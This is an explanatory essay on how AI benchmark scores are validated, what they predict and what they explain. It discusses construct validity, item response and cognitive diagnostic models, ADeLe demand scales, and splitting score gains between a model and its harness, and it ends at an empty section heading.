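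This method can also reveal that a benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ is a test of social bias. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at drawing conclusions from a text. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report this score as their only measure of bias.

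These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same capability in language models. The open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and if larger models are better at both, the rankings will agree for the same reason as in the three-year example. Desai and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so release date is probably not the whole explanation. But each group still mixes small and large models, and they did not remove the general component before looking for differences.

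Low correlations between the parts of a score are not always a fault either. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not be correlated. A safety score could likewise be a sensible summary without measuring any single property, as long as nobody claims that it does.

### Three accounts of what a test measures

None of these statistics shows what would make a test a measure of reasoning. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three answers from the theory of psychological testing.

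On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes its liquid expand. A reasoning benchmark would meet it if reasoning ability were a real internal property of models and models with more of it scored higher as a result.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws and correlations that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this view, a benchmark measures reasoning if its scores relate to scores for constructs such as memory and knowledge as a theory of reasoning predicts.

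Under the inferential account, which Samuel Messick put forward in 1989, researchers judge each conclusion drawn from a score by the support for that conclusion, and the construct does not have to exist. Kane's argument-based view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopted, is a later version of this account.

Freiesleben now argues that research on language models should build on Cronbach and Meehl. He objects that the causal account requires too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers.

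A defender of the causal account could accept this and stop attributing capabilities to models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, so this would leave only a pattern of correlations, which is what the nomological account already describes.

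He objects that the inferential account offers little help in working out what reasoning is. Evaluators must decide what reasoning covers before they can judge whether a score supports a conclusion about it. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

### What the network would require for reasoning

Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Ilić and Gignac also tried. The theory has three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. It links reasoning to tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solving syllogisms and planning. In the example, it also relates reasoning to other capabilities, predicting that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence.

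An evaluator first writes down this network, then builds and checks a benchmark for each task. The items must cover the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Two separately built benchmarks for the same task should agree. If the score stands in for some real-world skill, such as filling in tax forms, it should also correlate with that skill. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, the evaluator calculates this score for every model on a leaderboard and checks whether it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

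If the check fails, either the benchmarks or the theory could be flawed, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

The argument is convincing that evaluators should say what they mean by reasoning before they write the questions. The final check is less convincing because of the problem with pooling models from different years. On a leaderboard that spans several generations, reasoning will correlate with working memory if models have improved at both, even if the two are unrelated. It will also correlate with emotional intelligence if models have improved at that, even if the theory says the two are independent. This makes the predicted correlation with working memory too easy to find, and the predicted independence from emotional intelligence almost impossible to confirm. The network would have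 to specify which models to compare and allow for their size and release date.

Starting from a human theory causes another difficulty. Ilić and Gignac could not get the theory's abilities to fit, and Desai and colleagues could not separate reasoning from knowledge. If evaluators blame the benchmarks for every such failure, no result can count against the theory. Freiesleben allows them to revise the network, but acknowledges that this changes what "reasoning" means. He started from a human theory to keep the word close to its everyday sense, and every revision would weaken that advantage.

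Borsboom objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes that they cannot establish a cause, but replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. This holds only if the models differ in the ability, because an ability they all had to the same degree would produce no correlation.

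Freiesleben also expects networks to work better for language models than for people, because it is easy to give the same model many tests. In practice many results are missing, as in Ho and colleagues' table. Desai and colleagues completed their table by running the tests themselves, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips.

Freiesleben wants to keep the other two accounts as well. He cites proposals to combine all three, in which the network gives a construct its meaning, the inferential account covers practical use, and a causal interpretation is added where possible.

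### When does one model have a capability?

Correlations describe a group of models. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask what it means to say that one particular model can do something. In short, they answer that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions.

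The full definition replaces trying with a condition about what best explains the model's output. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing the next word, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

Harding and Sharadin add the extra condition because a right answer can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. To detect such cases, they propose changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The reply of "57" fails because it would not change with the numbers.

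Evaluators then discard every output that fails the test and calculate the model's success rate on the rest. This can raise or lower the score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 sums right, for a benchmark score of 80%. If the 20 wrong replies are refusals, which stay the same whatever the numbers in the sum, evaluators discard them and the score rises to 100% (80 of 80). If the 20 wrong replies are genuine attempts but 20 of the right ones are fixed replies like "57", evaluators discard those 20 right replies and the score falls to 75% (60 of 80).

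The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that a low score under one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, because the model might succeed under another prompt. Similarly, an art expert who can't spot a forged vase in poor light hasn't lost the ability to do so. To show that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to try several sets of conditions, and may still miss one under which the model would succeed.

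This approach avoids the problem of pooled years because it needs no other models for comparison. It works best for narrow capabilities like addition, where everyone can agree on which changes should affect the answer. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some capabilities, such as translation, almost any change to the text is relevant. Their test also can't distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour, and they think evaluators may then have to look inside the model. The definition sets no threshold for reliability, because that depends on the capability. For example, a single success at producing hate speech may be cause for concern.

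### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators rely on a theory of capability even if they never mention one. Someone who reports average accuracy treats every question as equally informative and every deviation from the true score as random noise. These are assumptions of classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. Jo and Wilson compared it with three alternatives.

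| Theory | What a higher score means | What the evaluator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | More right answers on average | Only the answers |
| Item response theory | A higher position on a scale of ability, given how hard the questions were | The difficulty of each question and how strongly it depends on ability |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Better mastery of a particular skill | A list of the skills that each question needs |
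| Bayesian network of skills | The same, but some skills depend on others | The list, and a map of how the skills depend on each other |

In a cognitive diagnostic model, the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires two skills, addition and subtraction. An AI system with both skills will usually answer correctly but may slip, and one that lacks either skill will usually answer incorrectly but may guess correctly. The evaluator uses the answers to many such questions to work out which skills the system lacks.

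Jo and Wilson gave eight tasks to seven open language models, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the answers under all four theories. The first two theories generally ranked the models in the same order, but could give different estimates of how well a model had done. One Qwen model was equally accurate at naming words from a category and detecting sarcasm, but item response theory gave a lower estimate of its ability at sarcasm because those questions were easier.

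The other two theories gave different estimates of the AI models' social reasoning. The AI models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnostic model could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. Jo and Wilson's Bayesian network also included world knowledge, so it could attribute part of the failure to that, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

This is a small demonstration. Jo and Wilson drew up the map of skills themselves, and they don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. The last two theories also gave mostly similar estimates. But the social reasoning result is hard to dismiss, because a reader who saw only one of the two estimates couldn't tell that it depended on one box in a diagram.

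Jo and Wilson also question the assumption that errors are random. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same few people write all the questions. If a model handles their style poorly, the errors all lower its score, and adding more questions in that style won't cancel them out. Jo and Wilson accept that developers need quick, simple scores while they are building a model. They propose an Evaluation Card for anyone who wants to draw broader conclusions. On it, evaluators record what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills the tasks share, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Jo and Wilson also recommend that evaluators repeat the analysis under another theory where possible and explain any differences.

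## What can one score predict?

How well a score predicts new results depends largely on how similar the new cases are to those in the test. New questions of the same kind are the most similar, followed by other benchmarks, real tasks, and systems that nobody has built yet.

### More questions of the same kind

The error of 0.3 on the ten arithmetic problems is an empirical error, because it comes from items the model actually answered. A prediction about further problems is about the expected error, which Freiesleben and Zezulka define as:

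$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$X$ is a random problem from some source, $Y$ is its correct answer and $\ell$ is again the penalty for a wrong answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything the source could produce. Nobody can observe the expected error, but the empirical error is a good estimate of it under three conditions:

- The test items are independent of the model, so its developer didn't train it on them.
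- Each item is an independent draw from the same source.
- There are enough items for chance differences to average out.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call these conditions sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, developers may use their test results to adjust their next model, which makes the model depend on the test. The score can still be a fair estimate, but its margin of error may be much wider, so the test needs more items.

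Nobody can test the second condition directly, and it's easy to violate. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets 70% of them right. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. But if the questions come from 20 templates, ten from each, and the model gets either all or none of each ten right, there are only 20 independent observations and the standard error is about 10 points. For this reason, Reynolds wants evaluators who make claims about new templates to hold out whole templates rather than random questions.

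Even when all three conditions hold, evaluators have to say which accuracy they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

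Suppose systems A and B each give the same answers every time they take a 200-question benchmark. A gets 140 right and B gets 148, so B's benchmark accuracy is certain to be four percentage points higher on every run. B gets 34 questions right that A misses, and A gets 26 right that B misses. A split of 34 to 26 could easily come from the choice of questions, so B might not be ahead on a new set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

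The standard error is commonly calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This model usually gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions.

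Their model also separates two sources of variation that an average combines, differences between questions and differences between a language model's repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Results on the penguin task varied more from question to question than on the fallacy task, but varied less when a model answered the same question again. An evaluator who wants a better forecast for new penguin questions therefore needs more questions, while repeating the existing questions helps more on the fallacy task than on the penguin task.

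### Why order survives better than level

ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, provides some of the best evidence on what happens when the data change. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers used the same images for years and could adapt their methods to them, so the models were no longer independent of the test.

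In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked whether years of adapting models to the old test had inflated their scores by collecting new images with the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, successful models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Adaptation to the old test does not seem to explain the drop, because it should not make the gap shrink over time, and the gap was smaller for the newer, more accurate models. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images probably differed subtly from the old ones, even though they had tried to repeat the procedure exactly.

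Under the logistic curve behind Epoch's index, two models can keep the same order on a new benchmark even when their scores change a lot. Suppose the models have capabilities of 140 and 150, and a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 has a difficulty of 130. Their expected scores are 73% and 88%. On a new benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 145, they are 38% and 62%. Both scores have fallen by more than 25 points, but the better model still has the higher expected score, as it will on any benchmark that depends on the same capability, however hard the questions are. If the order does change, the cause is something other than difficulty, such as chance or a benchmark that draws on a different ability.

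Other image datasets show a similar pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that 16 models trained on ImageNet kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt trained models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet. Six learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet produced similar gains on ImageNot.

They argue from this that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress. Researchers use a benchmark to decide which methods to adopt. If the method that wins on ImageNet also wins on other images, researchers can pick the right one without knowing its error rate on those images. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the argument and limit their own conclusion about ImageNet to rankings.

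Rankings are useful to researchers choosing between methods, but they don't show whether the best model is good enough. A hospital can't infer from a model's first place that it will misread fewer than 5% of scans. Rankings also leave out the size of a lead. When experts relabelled ImageNet so that a photograph could have several correct labels, the gains from one model to the next became smaller. The evidence on rankings comes from ordinary photographs. Small distortions of an image can make accuracy fall sharply, so it's unclear how different images could be from ImageNet's before the order changed.

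### Predicting benchmarks a model hasn't taken

If one number, or a few, can summarise what a language model can do, they should predict its scores on benchmarks that weren't used to estimate them. This is a harder test for a capability index, and Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using their own statistical model rather than Epoch's. They gave 65 language models the same 109,564 items from 163 tasks.

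In their formula, the probability that a language model answers item $x$ correctly is:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_g + k_1\theta_1 + \dots + k_d\theta_d - \delta_x)\big)$$

$\theta_g$ is a general ability that counts for every item, and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_d$ are further abilities. The weights $k_1$ to $k_d$ show how much the item depends on each further ability, $\delta_x$ is the item's difficulty and $\alpha_x$ is its slope. Without the further abilities, the formula would be the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, applied to single items.

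Krumdick and colleagues fitted the formula to 55 of the language models. They then gave each of the other ten a few items and predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models. The method chose each item based on the model's previous answers. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, because a predictable answer adds little.

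The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 items, and by less than 6 after 128. Some of that error is unavoidable, because each task's true score came from only 128 answers. If a model's expected accuracy is 70%, chance alone would put even a perfect forecast off by about three points on average. The formula with several abilities did better than one with a single ability and better than simple baselines.

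This is impressive for 16 answers, but the tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The other 55 models had already answered every item, and their answers showed how hard each item was and which abilities it depended on. Nobody has that information about a new benchmark. The main analysis also left out models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

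The result therefore supports filling gaps in a table of known models and known benchmarks. It also suggests that a single number leaves out information useful for this, though the general ability still matters a lot. Krumdick and colleagues fitted the formula so that it was pulled towards using the general ability alone, because this made it more stable when there were few answers.

### Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks

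Prediction is harder when the new task has a different form. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) asked whether models that do well on tests of common sense also do well on tasks that should require it. They used four popular benchmarks: WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), Social IQA (social situations) and Physical IQA (everyday objects). They added a repaired version of each, with some questions removed or reworded.

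They gave 23 open models from six families these tests and eight further tasks. In False Beliefs, a model chooses the option that fits what a character wrongly believes. TRIP is about the physical consequences of a sequence of actions. The others covered emotions, sarcasm, implied meaning, presupposition, indirect requests and the timing of events. Three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science served as controls, to show whether a commonsense score adds anything to a general impression of how good a model is.

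The commonsense scores predicted performance well on only a few tasks. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, and TRIP also correlated clearly and positively with the benchmarks. Sarcasm did too when Gevers and Daelemans measured accuracy, but less consistently on another measure. For the emotion, presupposition, timing and indirect-request tasks, no positive correlation was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of comparisons. For implied meaning, some correlations were negative.

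A buyer who picked a model by its commonsense score would often have picked badly. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, which is not much better than the roughly 7.7 places expected between two unrelated rankings of 23 models. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had at most about one model in common.

Gevers and Daelemans then used the scores to predict results for model families excluded from training. They trained their method on five families and used it to predict results for the sixth. They rated the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and negative values are worse than guessing the average.

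| Task | Prediction from model size and controls | With the best set of commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These are large gains for two of the eight tasks. But each "best set" is the best of three that Gevers and Daelemans tried, which inflates the gains somewhat, and they had only six families to predict. In a separate analysis that adjusted for model size, family and the control scores, no correlation remained significant. With 23 models, that analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

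Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Most repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception, a reworded WinoGrande, had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs. It was also hard to tell from a benchmark's subject what it would predict. Benchmarks and tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, were on the whole less closely correlated than pairs from different areas.

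Some of these failures may be due to the tasks themselves. The emotion task has only 31 questions, so a model with an expected accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, and such a noisy score is hard to predict. All eight tasks are also multiple-choice tests. Gevers and Daelemans took the option to which a model gave the highest average probability as its answer, so no model had to write a reply. They did this to keep conditions the same across tests, but it means that the study provides little evidence about work for actual users. It does show that a commonsense score can fail to predict even multiple-choice results.

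### Scores that ranked models the wrong way round

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' scores on psychological questionnaires with behaviour closer to ordinary use. Psychologists use these questionnaires to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They have no answer key, and they concern propensities (what a system tends to do), whereas most benchmarks concern what a system can do.

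Jung and colleagues gave the questionnaires to 17 language models and then set them related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got wealthier ones. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague.

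The questionnaire scores didn't predict behaviour, although they did well by another standard. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47, and two other correlations also had the direction and rough size that theory predicts. Freiesleben's network of constructs requires this kind of agreement. But the scores' correlations with the matching tasks were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism, models with higher questionnaire scores tended to show less bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but described women in its letters as warm and generous, language that can count against a job candidate.

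A likely reason is that the questionnaires are too obvious. Developers train models not to agree with offensive statements, and a question asking for an opinion about women or Black people may trigger that training when a request for a letter does not. Jung and colleagues also noticed that larger models in a family often had lower racism scores but more biased housing recommendations. A small model might appear less biased because it doesn't know which neighbourhoods are well off.

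The tasks can also be criticised. Jung and colleagues used one task for each of the three constructs, and only 16 models followed the instructions well enough to be compared. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that studies of this kind, including theirs, often rely on behavioural measures that nobody has independently validated. Counting words in reference letters may not be a good measure of sexism, but the questionnaire is still a poor predictor of what the letters contain, and someone who used it to choose a model for writing them would have tended to choose one of the worse ones.

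For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, an average score also may not show how reliable they are. An agent that scores 80% might solve the same 80% of tasks every time, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each task at each attempt. A user can rely on the first agent for the tasks it solves, but the second has only a 33% chance of completing any given task five times in a row. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs and recommended that evaluators treat reliability as a goal in its own right. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports of agents that do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

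### Will the prediction hold for later systems?

All of these relationships come from systems that existed at the time of the study. Reynolds treats a later system as a new case, even if it has the same product name. To support a claim about future systems, an evaluator would have to fit the relationship on older systems and test it on newer ones.

There's some evidence that such relationships can change quickly. Reynolds cites a 2026 analysis by Krakauer of results on four benchmarks. Among systems from 2023 and 2024, the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance, so a single number would have reproduced almost all the differences between them. After models that reason at length before answering arrived, its share fell to 64%, and the ratio of the first component to the second fell from 15 to 1.8.

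Krakauer describes the analysis as preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor. Still, an evaluator in 2024 would have had good reason to think that one number was enough for these benchmarks, and would soon have been wrong. Epoch's finding that a five-point increase on its index went with a doubling of the time horizon also describes the models of its time, and it needs to be checked as new ones appear.

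### Predicting success on a single item

A more basic limit of an average is that it gives the same forecast for every item. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even an obviously easy one.

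Their alternative, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), describes items and systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much material it contains, both of which also make it harder.

The first step is to rate the items. Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0, where the item doesn't require the capability at all, to 5 and above, with three example items per level. A language model applies the guides, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's ratings. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The first version of the collection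 has 16,108 items from 63 tasks, each rated on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

The levels also have a rough meaning in terms of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as:

$$L = \log_B\left(\frac{\sqrt{B}}{p}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the world's population that would get the item right, and $B$ is the base of the scale. If $B$ were 10, an item that one person in ten could solve would be at level 1.5, and an item that one in a hundred could solve would be at level 2.5. Each further level would cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of ten.

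The second step is to run a system on the collection and plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand on each scale. The system usually succeeds less often as demand rises, and the curve gives its ability level on that scale. The 18 levels together form the system's ability profile. Unlike a position on Epoch's index, the profile doesn't change when someone adds other systems to the analysis.

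The third step is prediction. Suppose that, on four of the scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the item requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has level 2. For more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, on the system's past results. The assessor takes an item's 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard it is to guess the answer, and estimates the probability that the system will succeed. Unlike Krumdick and colleagues' method, it can do this for an item that no system has answered.

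Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models, comparing it with assessors that work from an item's text, using either a numerical representation or a language model trained for the purpose. The assessor that used demand ratings made better predictions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data. That makes sense, because an assessor that has learned which words go with failure in a chemistry benchmark may have learned nothing about a law benchmark, whereas a reasoning demand of 4 is supposed to mean the same in both.

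This doesn't show that all 18 scales are needed for prediction. Zhou and colleagues say that unusualness, amount of material and ease of guessing account for an important part of what makes success predictable, and none of the three is a capability. The amount of material matters because more material gives a system more chances to make an error. If a system gets a simple sum right 95% of the time, it will get ten such sums in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though each sum is no harder. The 15 models included OpenAI's o1 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the test would have to be repeated on current systems.

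### When is a total enough?

An example with two abilities shows when a profile improves a prediction. Suppose the chance of success on an item follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2:

$$p = \sigma(2(\text{ability} - \text{demand}))$$

Systems A and B have the same total, but A is stronger in knowledge and B in reasoning. Each item requires level 3 of one ability and none of the other.

| System | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total | Success on a reasoning item | Success on a knowledge item |
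|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12% | 88% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 88% | 12% |

On a reasoning item, A is one level below what the item requires, so its chance of success is σ(−2), or about 0.12. B is one level above the requirement, so its chance is σ(2), or about 0.88. Someone who knew only the totals would have to make the same forecast for both systems.

If half the items in a benchmark require reasoning and half require knowledge, both systems will score 50%. They'll also both score 50% on a new set with the same mix, so the total predicts that average as well as the profile does. But if 80% of the new items require reasoning, A will score about 27% and B about 73%.

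The total also predicts as well as the profile if systems' abilities rise and fall together. If every system had equal levels of reasoning and knowledge, a total of 6 could only mean 3 and 3, and the profile would add no information. Real models may be close to this when a study covers many sizes and generations. Desai and colleagues, for instance, improved prediction very little by separating reasoning from knowledge. Differences in profile are likely to matter more among models of similar size and date.

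Finally, a profile adds little when items are very easy or very hard for all the systems being compared. On a reasoning item at level 0, A would succeed 98% of the time and B almost always. At level 7, A would almost never succeed and B would succeed about 0.2% of the time. A profile adds the most on items whose demands fall between the two systems' abilities.

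## Can a score explain why a system succeeds or fails?

Predicting results on new items requires only a pattern that continues to hold, but explaining a result also requires identifying what produced it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how much explanation adds to prediction.

### The barometer and the storm

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. For example, an astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The deduction is a prediction if the astronomer makes it before the eclipse and an explanation if it comes afterwards.

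Critics found cases where evidence predicts something without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Anyone who knows the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the Sun can calculate the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. An explanation can also fail to predict. Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so syphilis explains it. Yet most of them never develop it, so a doctor who predicted it for all of them would usually be wrong. In 1965 Hempel still maintained that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

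James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if its cause had been different. The test is to intervene on the suspected cause, changing it in a way that can affect the outcome only through that cause. Syphilis is a cause of paresis because treating it early prevents paresis, whereas a barometer's needle is not a cause of storms, since forcing it down doesn't bring one.

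Like the barometer, a benchmark score can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose systems that do well on the 100 legal questions also tend to write better memos. A developer who trains a system on the answers to those questions will raise its score without changing its memos. To test the explanation claim, that the model beat its predecessor on the legal benchmark because of its new training data, the developer would have to intervene by training the new model again on the old data and seeing whether the lead disappears.

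The statistician Galit Shmueli shows in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the two aims can even favour different statistical models. She splits the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

Bias is how far off a model's predictions would be on average if analysts fitted it to many samples. Estimation variance is how much those predictions would change from sample to sample. Suppose noise contributes 10 to every model's error. A model that includes all the true causes has no bias, but it has many quantities to estimate from little data, so its variance is 9 and its total error is 10 + 9 = 19. A simpler model that leaves out a weak cause has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2, so its total error is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. The simpler model predicts better, although it describes the causes wrongly.

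### Is "low ability" an explanation?

People often explain a system's failure by saying its ability is low. If the failure is their only evidence of low ability, they have just repeated the result. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a 1673 comedy in which a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

One can reply that an ability does explain a failure if other evidence establishes the level of that ability and if the explanation applies to untested cases. For example, a shopkeeper who has seen glasses of one make break when they fall can cite their fragility to explain why another one broke and to predict what will happen if the next one falls. This explanation is shallow because it doesn't describe the structure of the glass, but evidence could have shown it to be false.

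The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues meet both conditions. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The rating of a new item comes from its text, and the ability comes from the system's results on other items, so neither depends on the failure to be explained. The ability also does not change when the mix of items changes. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, and its accuracy on the roughly 3,800 items used to estimate that ability is 62%. If an evaluator included each of the hardest items hundreds of times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. An evaluator could therefore distinguish a low score caused by harder items from one caused by a weaker system.

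Zhou and colleagues also describe their explanations as causal, and want to use them to ask what would happen if a system's ability were higher or an item's demand lower. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they rated the demands of existing items and didn't change them. Items that demand a lot of one capability often demand a lot of others too. Two of the rank correlations between scales are above 0.8, and both involve the scale for learning and abstraction. To limit this overlap, they leave out items on which another demand is higher than the one they are studying, but the remaining items can still have other demands that are equally high.

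An evaluator could test the causal claim by rewriting items. In the puzzle about Sally's marble, Sally could stay in the room and watch Anne move it. The puzzle would then require less understanding of other minds, while its length and vocabulary would stay almost the same. If a system failed the original and solved the new version, the explanation would have passed Woodward's test. Intervening on an ability is harder, since nobody knows how to raise one ability of a finished model without changing the others. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length have higher abilities in logic and, more surprisingly, in social understanding. But those models also differ from the rest in ways besides this training.

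Shmueli's point also applies here. Good forecasts from the demand ratings are evidence that the ratings carry information about success, but they don't show that the demands make the items hard.

### Dividing a gain between the model and the harness

Even the word "system" covers several possible causes. A score depends on everything in the test:

$$S = f(\text{model},\ \text{harness},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{budget},\ \text{items},\ \text{scorer})$$

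A system's budget is the computing, money or time it may use. When two test runs differ in only one of these inputs, the difference in their scores is the effect of that input under the test conditions, apart from chance. Published comparisons often change several inputs at once.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 80 on a benchmark where its old model scored 40. The old model ran in a plain harness and the new one in a harness adapted to that model. Someone then runs the old model in the adapted harness and the new model in the plain one.

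| | Plain harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 50 | 80 |

In the plain harness, the new model gains 10 points over the old one. With the old model, the adapted harness gains 15 points over the plain one. If the two effects simply added up, the new model would score 65 in the adapted harness. It actually scores 80, and the extra 15 points are the interaction, the part that appears only when both changes are present:

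$$80 - 50 - 55 + 40 = 15$$

The reported gain of 40 therefore consists of 10 points from the model, 15 from the harness and 15 from their interaction. There is no basis in the data for attributing the interaction to either one alone. The new model adds 10 points with the plain harness and 25 with the adapted one, and both figures are correct answers to Woodward's question about what would have happened otherwise.

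Without the new model, the score would have been 25 points lower, and without the adapted harness it would have been 30 points lower. These differences add up to 55 points, more than the whole gain of 40, because both include the interaction between the model and the harness. An analyst can split the interaction evenly, which credits the model with 17.5 points and the harness with 22.5. This split is a convention for sharing credit, since the new model does not gain 17.5 points with any harness in the table.

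### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

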